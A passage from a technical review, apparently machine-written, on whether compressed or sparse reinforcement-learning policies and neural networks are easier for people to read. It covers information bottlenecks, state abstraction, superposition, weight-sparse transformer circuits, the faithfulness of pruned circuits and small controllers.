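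Training adjusts the encoder, the model and the policy together to increase this quantity. The model becomes better at predicting codes, the encoder learns to produce codes that are easy to predict, and the policy learns to reach situations where the predictions hold. A separate network estimates future reward from the full state to guide training, but the policy does not use this network when acting.

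Eysenbach and colleagues compared Robust Predictable Control with the bottlenecks of Igl and of Lu and their colleagues, and with a bottleneck attached to a network that has a memory. On a simulated two-legged walker with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, Robust Predictable Control scored 3,562 points, the network with a memory scored 1,978, and the other bottlenecks scored around 530. The researchers report up to five times the reward of a standard bottleneck, although the ratio here is closer to seven. All the methods were compared at the same bit rate. A policy that uses few bits often scores lower on the task it was trained for than an agent with no limit on bits, which the researchers call the main limitation.

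Charging for information also changed how the agents behaved. In a driving simulation, agents with smaller information budgets overtook fewer cars, because overtaking requires knowing precisely where other vehicles are. When the researchers prevented overtaking, a tightly compressed agent stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres. An observer could probably predict the cautious agent more easily, although nobody tested that.

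"Predictable" in the title means predictable by the agent's own model. When the researchers withheld some observations, the agent carried on from its predicted codes and earned more than the other methods did. A theorem in the same work shows that an agent acting entirely on predictions loses at most √(C/2) of the maximum reward, where C is the information used over an episode in nats. With C at 0.02, that is a tenth of the maximum. Once C reaches 2, the bound no longer rules out losing all the reward, and a budget of 0.3 bits per observation passes that point after about ten observations. The evidence for robustness therefore comes from the experiments, in which compressed agents also coped better with heavier bodies, slippery floors and deliberately corrupted observations.

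Someone with a copy of the model could in principle forecast the agent's next actions from a single code. But the model is itself a neural network, and its forecasts take the form of the agent's private codes.

### Later ways of charging

More recent methods have the same aims but limit different quantities. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalises the number of bits needed to describe an agent's sequence of actions to someone who already has its sequence of codes. This penalty discourages erratic behaviour rather than observation.

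For robots that follow instructions, a hard limit on information can work better than a penalty for using it. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares the two on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving household objects. The hard limit passes only a few visual tokens (units of information about the image) to the part that generates actions, and the instruction influences which details they contain. This limit raised the average success rate from 83.2 to 97.0 percent. Adding a KL penalty lowered success, with or without the hard limit.

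When the robot passed along all its visual tokens, they were nearly the same whatever the instruction. Under the hard limit, the tokens depended on the instruction. This change is encouraging because the robot shortcut that Gerigk and colleagues describe ignores the instruction, but success on ordinary tasks can't rule out that shortcut.

### Grouping states together

State abstraction compresses a policy and makes it easier to draw. It assigns every state to a group, and the agent chooses its action based only on the group. Abel and colleagues look for groups that let the agent reproduce an expert's behaviour. To find them, they use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how few bits are needed to keep errors below a given level.

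Their ideal objective adds the number of groups to β times the reward lost compared with the expert. They know of no efficient way to minimise it, so they use a related quantity that bounds it from above:

$$H(S_\phi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(a|s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(a|\phi(s))\big)\right]$$

H(S_φ) is the average number of bits needed to name a group, and the second term measures how far the grouped policy departs from the expert's. Here a larger β means less compression. The algorithm starts with random groups. It moves each state to a group that is common and whose policy resembles the expert's in that state, recalculates the groups and their policies, and repeats until little changes. The preference for common groups plays the same role as the preference for frequent actions in policy compression.

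The researchers tested this on an 11 by 11 grid divided into four connected rooms, with a goal in the top right corner. With all the squares in one group, the best policies lost around 0.45 in value. Two groups were nearly enough to match the expert, and with four the agent could mostly move up in one region, right in another, and so on. On a grid this small, anyone could colour in the groups and read off the agent's next move. If someone moved the goal, the coloured map would still correctly predict the agent's moves, even though the agent would be heading for the original corner.

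This method needs an expert to copy. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, instead uses a description of how the environment works to compress states and actions together into groups while the agent plans. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimates of future reward is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of the error from unfinished learning within the current groups and the error from the grouping itself, where γ is the factor that discounts reward at each later step. Reducing the learning error far below the grouping error has little benefit, so the agent starts with coarse groups and refines them when the two errors become comparable.

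In three small tasks, the abstraction reached optimal performance while keeping far fewer distinctions than exact methods did. In one task, where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, it kept the equivalent of 13 percent of all state-action pairs, while the best exact method kept 20 percent. In a four-room task, the figures were 32 and 95 percent. The exact methods preserve every difference in value, including differences that never affect the best action.

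### What should a limited agent keep?

For some simple problems, theory gives an exact answer. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, study an agent that predicts several changing quantities from noisy observations and can retain only B bits about its history. When the quantities are independent, the best allocation gives quantity i

$$B_i=\max\left(0,\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{D}\right)$$

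bits, where λ_i is the variance of the best estimate that an unlimited agent could make. D is a cut-off, set so that the allocations add up to B.

Suppose three quantities have variances of 16, 4 and 0.25. An agent with 1 bit should spend it on the first. With 3 bits, it should spend 2 on the first and 1 on the second, which reduces the error due to limited memory from 20.25 with no bits to 2.25. It should spend nothing on the third until it has more than 5 bits.

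The agent therefore ignores whatever has varied little, such as the position of a coin that is always at the end of the level. Wen and colleagues let the designer give some errors more weight, so a rare but important quantity can still be encoded, but only if someone knows in advance that it matters. Their results are also about prediction, whereas an agent that chooses actions can change which things vary.

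An agent that plans has to divide its memory between different jobs. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave an agent 500 units of memory to split between a model of a corridor world and a plan for moving through it. Reward was low at either extreme and peaked at a roughly even split, because the agent needed enough memory both to remember the route and to plan its moves. In another task, they divided a small network between lasting knowledge and knowledge of the current situation. The agent earned about 0.3 reward per step when lasting knowledge got 10 percent of the units, and 0.2 when the split was even. With a much larger network, it earned around 0.3 at every split.

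Penalizing an agent for using information can also change how it chooses. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent choosing among three options with uncertain rewards. When the penalty was small, the agent chose each option with a frequency that roughly matched its estimate of the probability that the option was best. At moderate penalties it settled on the option with the highest expected reward, and at very high penalties it chose at random.

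The random choices seem to come from the training algorithm. Always taking the option that is best on average would earn more reward than choosing at random, and it also uses no information about the particular situation. But the algorithm starts from random choice and runs for a fixed number of rounds, and when the penalty on information is very high, each round barely changes the policy. An agent under heavy compression may therefore behave unpredictably because training failed to find the simple policy that is optimal in theory.

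### Can people read the compressed agents?

No study appears to have trained policies under several different information penalties and measured how well people could predict what each policy would do. The experiments above measured reward, robustness, bits of information used, and transfer to new tasks. A few also examined the agents' internals.

Lu and colleagues write that a bottleneck improves interpretability because it separates an agent's encoder from the part that chooses actions. Their evidence is a plot of the encoder's codes for every state in a maze. They made it with t-SNE, a technique that draws long lists of numbers as points on a page, with similar lists placed close together where possible. Codes for states with similar expected rewards lay near each other, and states with the same best action tended to form clusters. This suggests an orderly code, but any competent agent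 has to separate states that need different actions, and there is no matching plot for the agent without a bottleneck. Nobody used the plot to predict the agent's behaviour. Lu and colleagues leave a rigorous study of the codes to future work, so their claim about interpretability remains untested.

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), which concerns language models, takes the opposite view, that people cannot interpret the code an ordinary bottleneck learns because it is a compressed list of continuous numbers. It replaces the code with a mask over the input that passes each sentence whole or not at all. A reader can then see exactly which sentences the model had to work with. A similar mask over the key and the two doors would show whether an agent ignored all three, but not how a more attentive agent compared the symbols.

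Eysenbach and colleagues measured how many numbers the policy's code used as the budget shrank. On a simulated running robot, the uncompressed policy used all 50. A budget of 10 bits per observation reduced this to 10 numbers, and a budget of 0.3 bits reduced it to 2. Two numbers are easier to plot than 50, but what they stood for is unknown, and each could have combined several facts about the robot's body.

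Abel and colleagues tried to reconstruct the screen of the video game Breakout from codes at two levels of compression. The lightly compressed code preserved the position of the paddle and the shape of the remaining bricks. Reconstructions from the heavily compressed code were poorer and blurred, as one would expect if the code had dropped visual detail, but the blur also makes it harder for a person to work out what the agent still knows.

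Rosas made the most informative measurements, looking for features that people would recognise. His agent maintained a ring of two to seven computers, where a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbours were down. The code for the state carried an average of 0.97 bits about how many machines had failed and 1.20 bits about the pattern of failures in neighbouring groups of three. The code for the action carried less, including 0.43 bits about the condition of the machines around the one to restart. These features overlap, so adding the figures wouldn't show how much of the code they explain. Rosas measured them only at the level of compression where the agent first came close to optimal performance, so the figures don't show whether the features become clearer or more mixed together as the penalty for using information rises.

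## Why do limits on neurons and limits on connections affect readability differently?

Designers can also shrink a network directly, by giving it fewer neurons or by keeping the neurons and removing most of the connections between them. Having too few neurons seems to make a network harder to read, because each neuron has to serve several purposes. Removing connections while keeping plenty of neurons seems to have the opposite effect, because it encourages training to assign those purposes to separate neurons.

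The evidence comes mostly from language models and from networks built to be as simple as possible. It shows fairly clearly that squeezing a computation into fewer neurons makes each neuron harder to interpret. Limiting connections during training seems to make models easier to read, although some of the tidy diagrams researchers have drawn from such models may not describe what the models compute.

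### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the key is a circle". Suppose the door agent must track three rare events (an alarm, a power cut and a flood) with only two neurons. It can store each event as an arrow in the plane the two neurons define. The alarm is (1, 0), the power cut is (−0.5, 0.87) and the flood is (−0.5, −0.87). Each arrow has length 1, and any two are 120 degrees apart.

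When only the alarm sounds, the two neurons hold (1, 0). To identify which events are happening, the next layer computes how far this point lies along each of the three arrows, which gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). It then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is (1, 0, 0), which matches the three features exactly even though they share two neurons.

| Events | First neuron | Second neuron | Recovered (alarm, power cut, flood) |
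|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Power cut | −0.5 | 0.87 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Flood | −0.5 | −0.87 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Alarm and power cut | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Power cut and flood | −1 | 0 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| All three | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

Two simultaneous events come back at half strength, and all three together cancel out, so the network registers nothing.

This is superposition, and the table shows why it makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron responds to all three events, and a value of −0.5 could mean either a power cut or a flood. The second responds to two of them. Neither neuron represents a single event, but anyone who knows the three arrows can easily decode the two values together.

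Sharing neurons is worthwhile only if the events are rare. Suppose each event happens independently with probability p. Without sharing, the network could give the alarm and the power cut a neuron each and always predict the average for floods, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). With the three arrows, the expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³, which is lower when p is below one third. At 5 percent, the error is about 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without it. At 50 percent, the events happen together so often that the error with sharing is more than twice the error from ignoring floods.

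### What decides whether a feature shares?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to find their own arrangements. Each network compressed a list of features x into fewer neurons and then tried to recover it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

W holds one arrow for each feature, and b is a list of constants that can cancel small amounts of interference. The researchers varied how rare the features were and each one's importance, meaning how heavily training weighted errors in it.

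How the network represented five features with two neurons depended on how rare the features were. When the features were always active, the two most important ones got a neuron each and the network ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their arrows forming a pentagon. The switches between such arrangements were abrupt, both in the trained networks and in the equations for the best possible solution.

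Without the ReLU, the unwanted −0.5s would stay in the answer. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The share of a dimension that feature i receives is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where W_i is the feature's arrow and Ŵ_i is the same arrow rescaled to length 1. In the three-event example, this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, so the three features use up exactly two dimensions. Features in opposite pairs get half a dimension each, and those in a pentagon get two fifths.

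*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats these shares as parts of a limited total. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions with others. The most important features get a full dimension each, and the least important get nothing. Agents that allocate a limited number of bits, as in the work of Wen and colleagues, also ignore whatever matters least, but a network with limited capacity keeps a middle group of features tangled together in shared dimensions.

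In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, this middle group exists only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much a quantity consists of rare, extreme values. For a feature that is either off or at one fixed strength, positive or negative, a kurtosis above 3 again means that it is active less than a third of the time.

When two features were always active together and there was room for only one, Elhage and colleagues' networks stored a blend of them. By analogy, the CoinRun agent might store "coin" and "end of the level" as a single feature. Inspecting that feature would not show which of the two the agent was pursuing.

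*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives limits on how many features can be active at once if a network is to recover exactly which ones are on. It treats each feature as simply on or off. When n features share d neurons and their directions are well spread, the network can almost always recover random sets of up to roughly d/log n active features. The limit falls to roughly √d if recovery has to work for every possible set. The paper also gives the exact limit for the most evenly spread arrangements. With 50 features in 25 neurons, recovery works for any three active features, and the paper shows a case in which it works for six.

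The features in a crowded layer therefore still exist, and a person who knew all the arrows could recover them too. But the reader has no list of the arrows and can no longer get one by looking at individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are in effect noisy simulations of much larger networks with few active parts, but they warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

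### Squeezing a readable layer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested this idea in a small language model trained on children's stories. The model's features came from training, not from the experimenter. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active at a time.

To measure how readable the neurons were, the researchers gave another language model the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and asked for a description. Using only that description, the model then predicted which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

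| Neurons per layer | Active at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Like the definition of readability used so far, the test requires the reader to predict something new. But the reader is a language model, and it predicts the activity of one neuron, not the behaviour of the whole network.

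Korznikov and colleagues then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to copy what one of the readable layers did. The copy was fairly accurate with an eighth as many neurons, but it was much harder to interpret. Each of its neurons was associated mainly with about 150 of the original ones. One neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time.

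A shortage of neurons explains only part of the difference, though. In models with no limit on how many neurons could be active, going from 1,024 neurons to 8,192 improved the score by just 0.06, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Limiting the number of active neurons added another 0.20. A network with enough neurons to separate its features may not do so unless training rewards it.

Limiting the number of active neurons reduces performance to some extent. The readable model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text about as well as the ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer. Within the range the researchers tested, cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight reduced performance by about as much as making the model 2.3 times wider improved it.

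### Charging for connections instead

Limiting connections also favors separation. In the three-event example, storing the events takes five connections, because only the one from the alarm to the second neuron is zero. Reading them back takes another five. If the network had three neurons, one for each event, it would need only three connections in and three out, and the events could no longer interfere. When connections are limited but neurons are not, the arrangement a person would find easiest to read is also among those that use the fewest connections.

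Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models similar to GPT-2, an early language model, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the connections and gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited how many neurons and other internal units could be active, but less strictly, to one in four.

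They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, using an automatic procedure that switched off as many nodes as possible while keeping the circuit's error below a target. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels through which parts of the model exchange information. They switched off, or ablated, a node by fixing it at its average value over the training data.

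The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The researchers did the same with dense models, which keep all their connections and predicted text about as well. The sparse models needed roughly one-sixteenth as many connections, and this advantage held when the researchers changed the target. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on those nodes.

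### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Text in Python can go in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe chooses the right closing mark in two stages, using 12 nodes and nine connections.

Early in the model, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects where a quotation begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.

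The remaining steps happen in an attention head, a part of the model that lets one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. At the end of the string, the head uses the detector's output to locate the opening mark, copies the mark's type from the type neuron's output, and raises the probability of the matching mark.

The circuit is fully readable because anyone who follows the description can predict what it will do with a new string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that a person might suggest the same algorithm, which is to remember which mark opened the string and repeat it. However, the components are not completely isolated from the rest of the model, since the two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses nine.

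### A readable circuit that counts badly

In another task, the model has to close a list, using one bracket for a flat list such as [1, 2] and two for a list inside another list. The circuit uses less computation than the obvious method, which is to count the open brackets.

The circuit first marks each open bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In its simplified form, the circuit has seven nodes and four connections.

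An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two open brackets in 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) give an average of 0.1, and so does one open bracket in ten tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long nested list would lower the average and make the model close only one bracket. They also predicted that extra open brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions held for the complete model as well as the extracted circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake.

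The bracket rule is a shortcut like "go left", and it fails when the length of the text changes. Limiting the connections helped people find the flaw and predict when it would matter, though it didn't prevent the model from learning a flawed rule.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which they could explain only partly, tracks whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines the variable's type, then uses the name to look up the type later. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other uses, so some superposition remains even when connections are scarce.

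### What sparse connections cost

Removing more connections from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same produced smaller circuits and better predictions. The best results came from many neurons with few connections between them, which is the clearest sign that the two limits work differently.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

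The researchers also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with translators that converted its internal activity into the dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

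### Does a small circuit describe the model?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. A small circuit may give the right answers without being faithful. The procedure that extracts a circuit searches for one with few nodes and low error. This search also favors compression, so it can find shortcuts that the model doesn't use.

In 2026, a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic repeated the OpenAI experiment with small models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced its main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model in two of three tasks, and in the third only some of them did. The comparison counted nodes, so it didn't depend on sparse models having fewer connections everywhere.

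Other results give less reason to trust the circuits that pruning finds. A circuit of around ten nodes could continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 percent of these right. Nothing in the training data would have taught the model to do this, so the pruning procedure had created a new behaviour by choosing which nodes to switch off.

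Some nodes also changed their role. In one circuit, a node responded negatively to women's names, but in the complete model it responded positively to men's names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In one circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head that normally attended back to the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence, and the circuit produced the answer by other means.

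The most telling test used sentences with two people in them, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. In the examples used for pruning, one person was always a man and the other a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the second name to choose the opposite pronoun. The researcher ran the procedure 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target. Many of those 77 gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The complete model gave it an average probability of 0.81 in these cases, so it must have been using a different rule.

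This is the same failure as in CoinRun, except that the shortcut is in the explanation rather than the model. A reader who trusted one of these circuits would predict that the model fails on cases it usually gets right.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a model's internal activity to a standard size, causes part of the problem. When most nodes are off, the activity shrinks, and the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes can then produce an effect that normally takes many. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. It made the circuits generalise more like the complete model in one case and less like it in another, so it is not a full solution.

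The researcher saw the results as evidence against the pruning method, but as little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The results also don't directly refute the quotation and bracket circuits. In the replication, the researcher set unused nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used average values, which the researcher thought might be more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes.

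There is better evidence for the bracket circuit than for most circuits, because it correctly predicted surprising mistakes by the complete model. It is hard to know how far to trust the diagram of a circuit that has passed only the size and accuracy tests.

### Reading one weight at a time

One can also compare sparse and dense models without extracting circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then asked a language model to write a short Python function that picks out such places. For one weight, the function only checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

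To test a function meant to explain a weight, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except at the positions the function selected. The function passed if keeping the weight there recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring it only at the other positions recovered no more than 25 percent. The function also had to select no more than half of all positions and keep working on ten new samples of text.

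About 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 9.6 percent in the replication's sparse model, 1.5 percent in its dense model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, another small dense model. The rates depended considerably on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

These results are good evidence that sparse training changes the model itself and doesn't just make it easier to prune. But at least 85 percent of the surviving weights in the sparse models did not pass the test, so most remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that knowing when a weight matters doesn't tell us what it computes. Their functions could use only nearby words, so weights with more abstract roles would have failed the test even if a good explanation existed.

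### Removing connections after training

Training a sparse model from the start takes a lot of compute, so removing connections from an ordinary model after training would be convenient. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this with image classifiers. Removing 70 percent of the weights and then briefly retraining kept accuracy within a few points of the original, while removing 90 percent lowered it by about 20 points.

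The remaining connections did divide more cleanly into groups. Zhang's measure of this rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70 percent of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90 percent removed. But the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, did not shrink. They contained about 15 percent of the original model's 74,160 nodes and a slightly larger share of the nodes in the pruned models.

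To guard against the faults that the replication had exposed, Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and limited the amplification from layer normalisation. Without that limit, the circuits in the most heavily pruned model would have looked smaller than they were. A separate test supported the circuits. Restoring the weights that pruning had removed from a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less.

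The circuits in the pruned models were three to nine times smaller when measured in connections, but only because those models had fewer connections everywhere. The same objection partly applies to the sixteenfold difference Gao and colleagues reported, which is also measured in connections. It doesn't fully explain their result, because most circuits in the replication were also smaller when measured in nodes. The studies more likely differ because of when connections were removed. A model trained under the limit can develop features that suit it, while a model that loses connections later has already spread its features out. This is not certain, because the models and tasks also differ.

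Two other methods start from a trained model and reportedly produce much simpler circuits. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing language models with a penalty on attention links between positions in the text. Unlike weights, these links are determined anew for each text. The training reduced them as far as possible while keeping the prediction error close to its original level.

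A model with 7 billion parameters kept only 0.44 percent of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. However, for each model, Draye and colleagues reported results from whichever method of switching off components gave the smallest circuits, and the replication showed that this choice can favour unfaithful circuits.

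*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a trained model's weights without retraining the model. It approximates a table of weights as the product of two sparse tables. Each unit between the two tables connects a few inputs to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off separately. This gives them more units to examine than the original model has. For the same performance on a task, the rewritten models needed fewer connections than competing methods did, and the approach worked on a model with 27 billion parameters.

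In that large model, Yan and colleagues replaced only one table of weights at a time. They replaced all the tables only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to adjust the remaining values to stop errors from building up. The method may avoid the extra computation that sparse training requires, but fewer connections are again only an indirect sign that a person would understand the result.

### How much of this applies to agents?

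Nearly all these models learned to predict text or classify images. The closest case to an agent comes from *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026). Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse models, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, to choose the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Each model is a policy whose state is the unfinished proof and whose action is the next step.

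Sheng and Fu tested whether a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero had learned the same circuit, but their result depended on how they ranked attention heads with tied scores. They listed the ten most important heads in each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. Many heads had tied scores. When the computer broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, the overlap was 0.666, which would suggest that the two models worked in much the same way. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap for the same models and circuits fell to 0.028.

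The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with about 0.155 expected by chance. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a dense policy works in the same way as a sparse policy with the same behaviour. This limits Gao and colleagues' hope that sparse models will reveal patterns that also occur in much larger dense ones.

Some findings were more robust. When a proof combined several rules, its circuit included components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, switching off these extra components reduced accuracy on combined proofs from nearly 100 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99 percent. The policy therefore needed the extra components specifically for combining rules, although Sheng and Fu could not show that different models shared them.

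The proof task leaves out much of what makes agents hard to predict. The model chooses one step and the attempt ends, so its choices never affect what it sees next. An agent that acts for longer can get itself into unusual situations, much as a program that keeps adding to a list would eventually make the bracket circuit fail.

Superposition may also matter less for some agents than for language models. In the toy models, features shared neurons only when they were rare, as they are in language, where most topics are absent from any given sentence. In CartPole, the pole's angle and the cart's speed matter at every moment. The theory predicts that a network with too few neurons for such a task would drop the least useful quantities and keep the others separate. An agent that explores a large world with many rare objects should share neurons more, as a language model does, and an agent built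 on a language model already has that model's shared neurons. These predictions come from very simple networks, and researchers still need to test them on trained policies.

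## Are small controllers, decision trees and short programs easier to read?

Some engineers build policies that a person can examine one part at a time, such as networks with a handful of neurons, decision trees or short programs. A person can usually follow how one of these policies reaches a single decision, as long as its inputs are recognisable, such as the position of a ball. Understanding the whole policy is harder, and small size doesn't guarantee it. Most researchers in this area measure size or speed and assume that readability follows.

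### A tree for every neuron

A network with ten neurons can still be hard to interpret if each neuron takes part in several behaviours. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure this. They ran a trained policy, recorded the state and every neuron's output, and fitted a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its output from the state. Each route through the tree is a rule. In a controller that balances a pendulum, for example, one neuron had a rule for when the pendulum is swinging clockwise and within roughly 80 degrees of upright.

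Three scores describe how cleanly the neurons divide the work, which researchers call disentanglement:

- Variance is how much a neuron's output changes while the same rule applies. Lower is better.
- The mutual information gap is how much more the best-matching neuron reveals about a rule than the next-best neuron does. Higher is better.
- Modularity is high when each neuron is related to one rule and not to many.

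Wang and colleagues compared these scores with the size of the explanation, measured by rules per neuron, conditions per rule and new concepts introduced. Earlier experiments had linked these measures to how quickly people respond to an explanation and how satisfied they are with it.

They tested six types of network, most of them recurrent, meaning they carry information from one step to the next. The table gives results for the pendulum and a simulated two-legged running robot.

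| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, runner | Variance, runner | Rules per neuron, runner | New concepts, runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.019 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| GRU | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.026 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| LSTM | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.021 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| CfC | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.011 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

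The sparsely wired neural circuit policy had the largest gap on both tasks and the shortest explanations on the runner. This fits the evidence that limiting connections helps, but the policy's neurons also follow different equations, so the wiring may not be the whole reason.

The next table shows how well each score's ranking of the networks agreed with the three measures of explanation size, where 1 is perfect agreement. The third task was steering a simulated car from camera images.

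| Task | Variance | Mutual information gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.43 to 0.51 | −0.11 to 0.16 |
| Runner | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Driving | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

On the pendulum, only the gap tracked explanation size, but on the runner, variance tracked it about as well as the gap did. The driving figures come from ranking just six networks, so adding a few more could easily change them.

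The rules helped predict which neurons the driving policy needed. Two of its eight neurons responded mainly to the car's speed, and a third had no rule, so Wang and colleagues expected these three to matter little. With any one of them removed, the car still covered at least 97 percent of the route, but removing any other neuron cut this to 29 percent or less. The rules were less useful for predicting single actions. Ten people who used them to guess which way the car would steer were right 60 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

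All six networks had similar numbers of neurons, so the comparison doesn't test whether smaller networks are easier to read. One extra experiment gives a hint, because a much larger network for the runner, with 128 neurons in the layer examined, scored as well on variance and modularity as the best small ones. But a reader would have to go through 128 trees instead of ten, and the scores don't reflect this because they are averages.

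### Networks small enough to plot

When a recurrent network has one or two neurons, a person can see its entire memory on a single page. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used such networks to predict the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people. In one task, a monkey chose between two options, one rewarded 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The network received the monkey's last choice and its outcome, and predicted the next choice.

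A one-unit network carries a single number from trial to trial. This number can be written as a preference, L, which is the natural log of the ratio of the probability of choosing option A to the probability of choosing option B. The monkey picks A or B and either gets a reward or doesn't, so there are four kinds of trial. Four curves, each showing how L changes after one kind of trial, therefore describe the whole network.

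Suppose L falls by 30 percent after every unrewarded choice of A. When L is 2, the animal chooses A 88 percent of the time. L drops to 1.4 after one failure (80 percent) and 0.98 after another (73 percent). If the failures continue, L approaches zero, where the animal has no preference.

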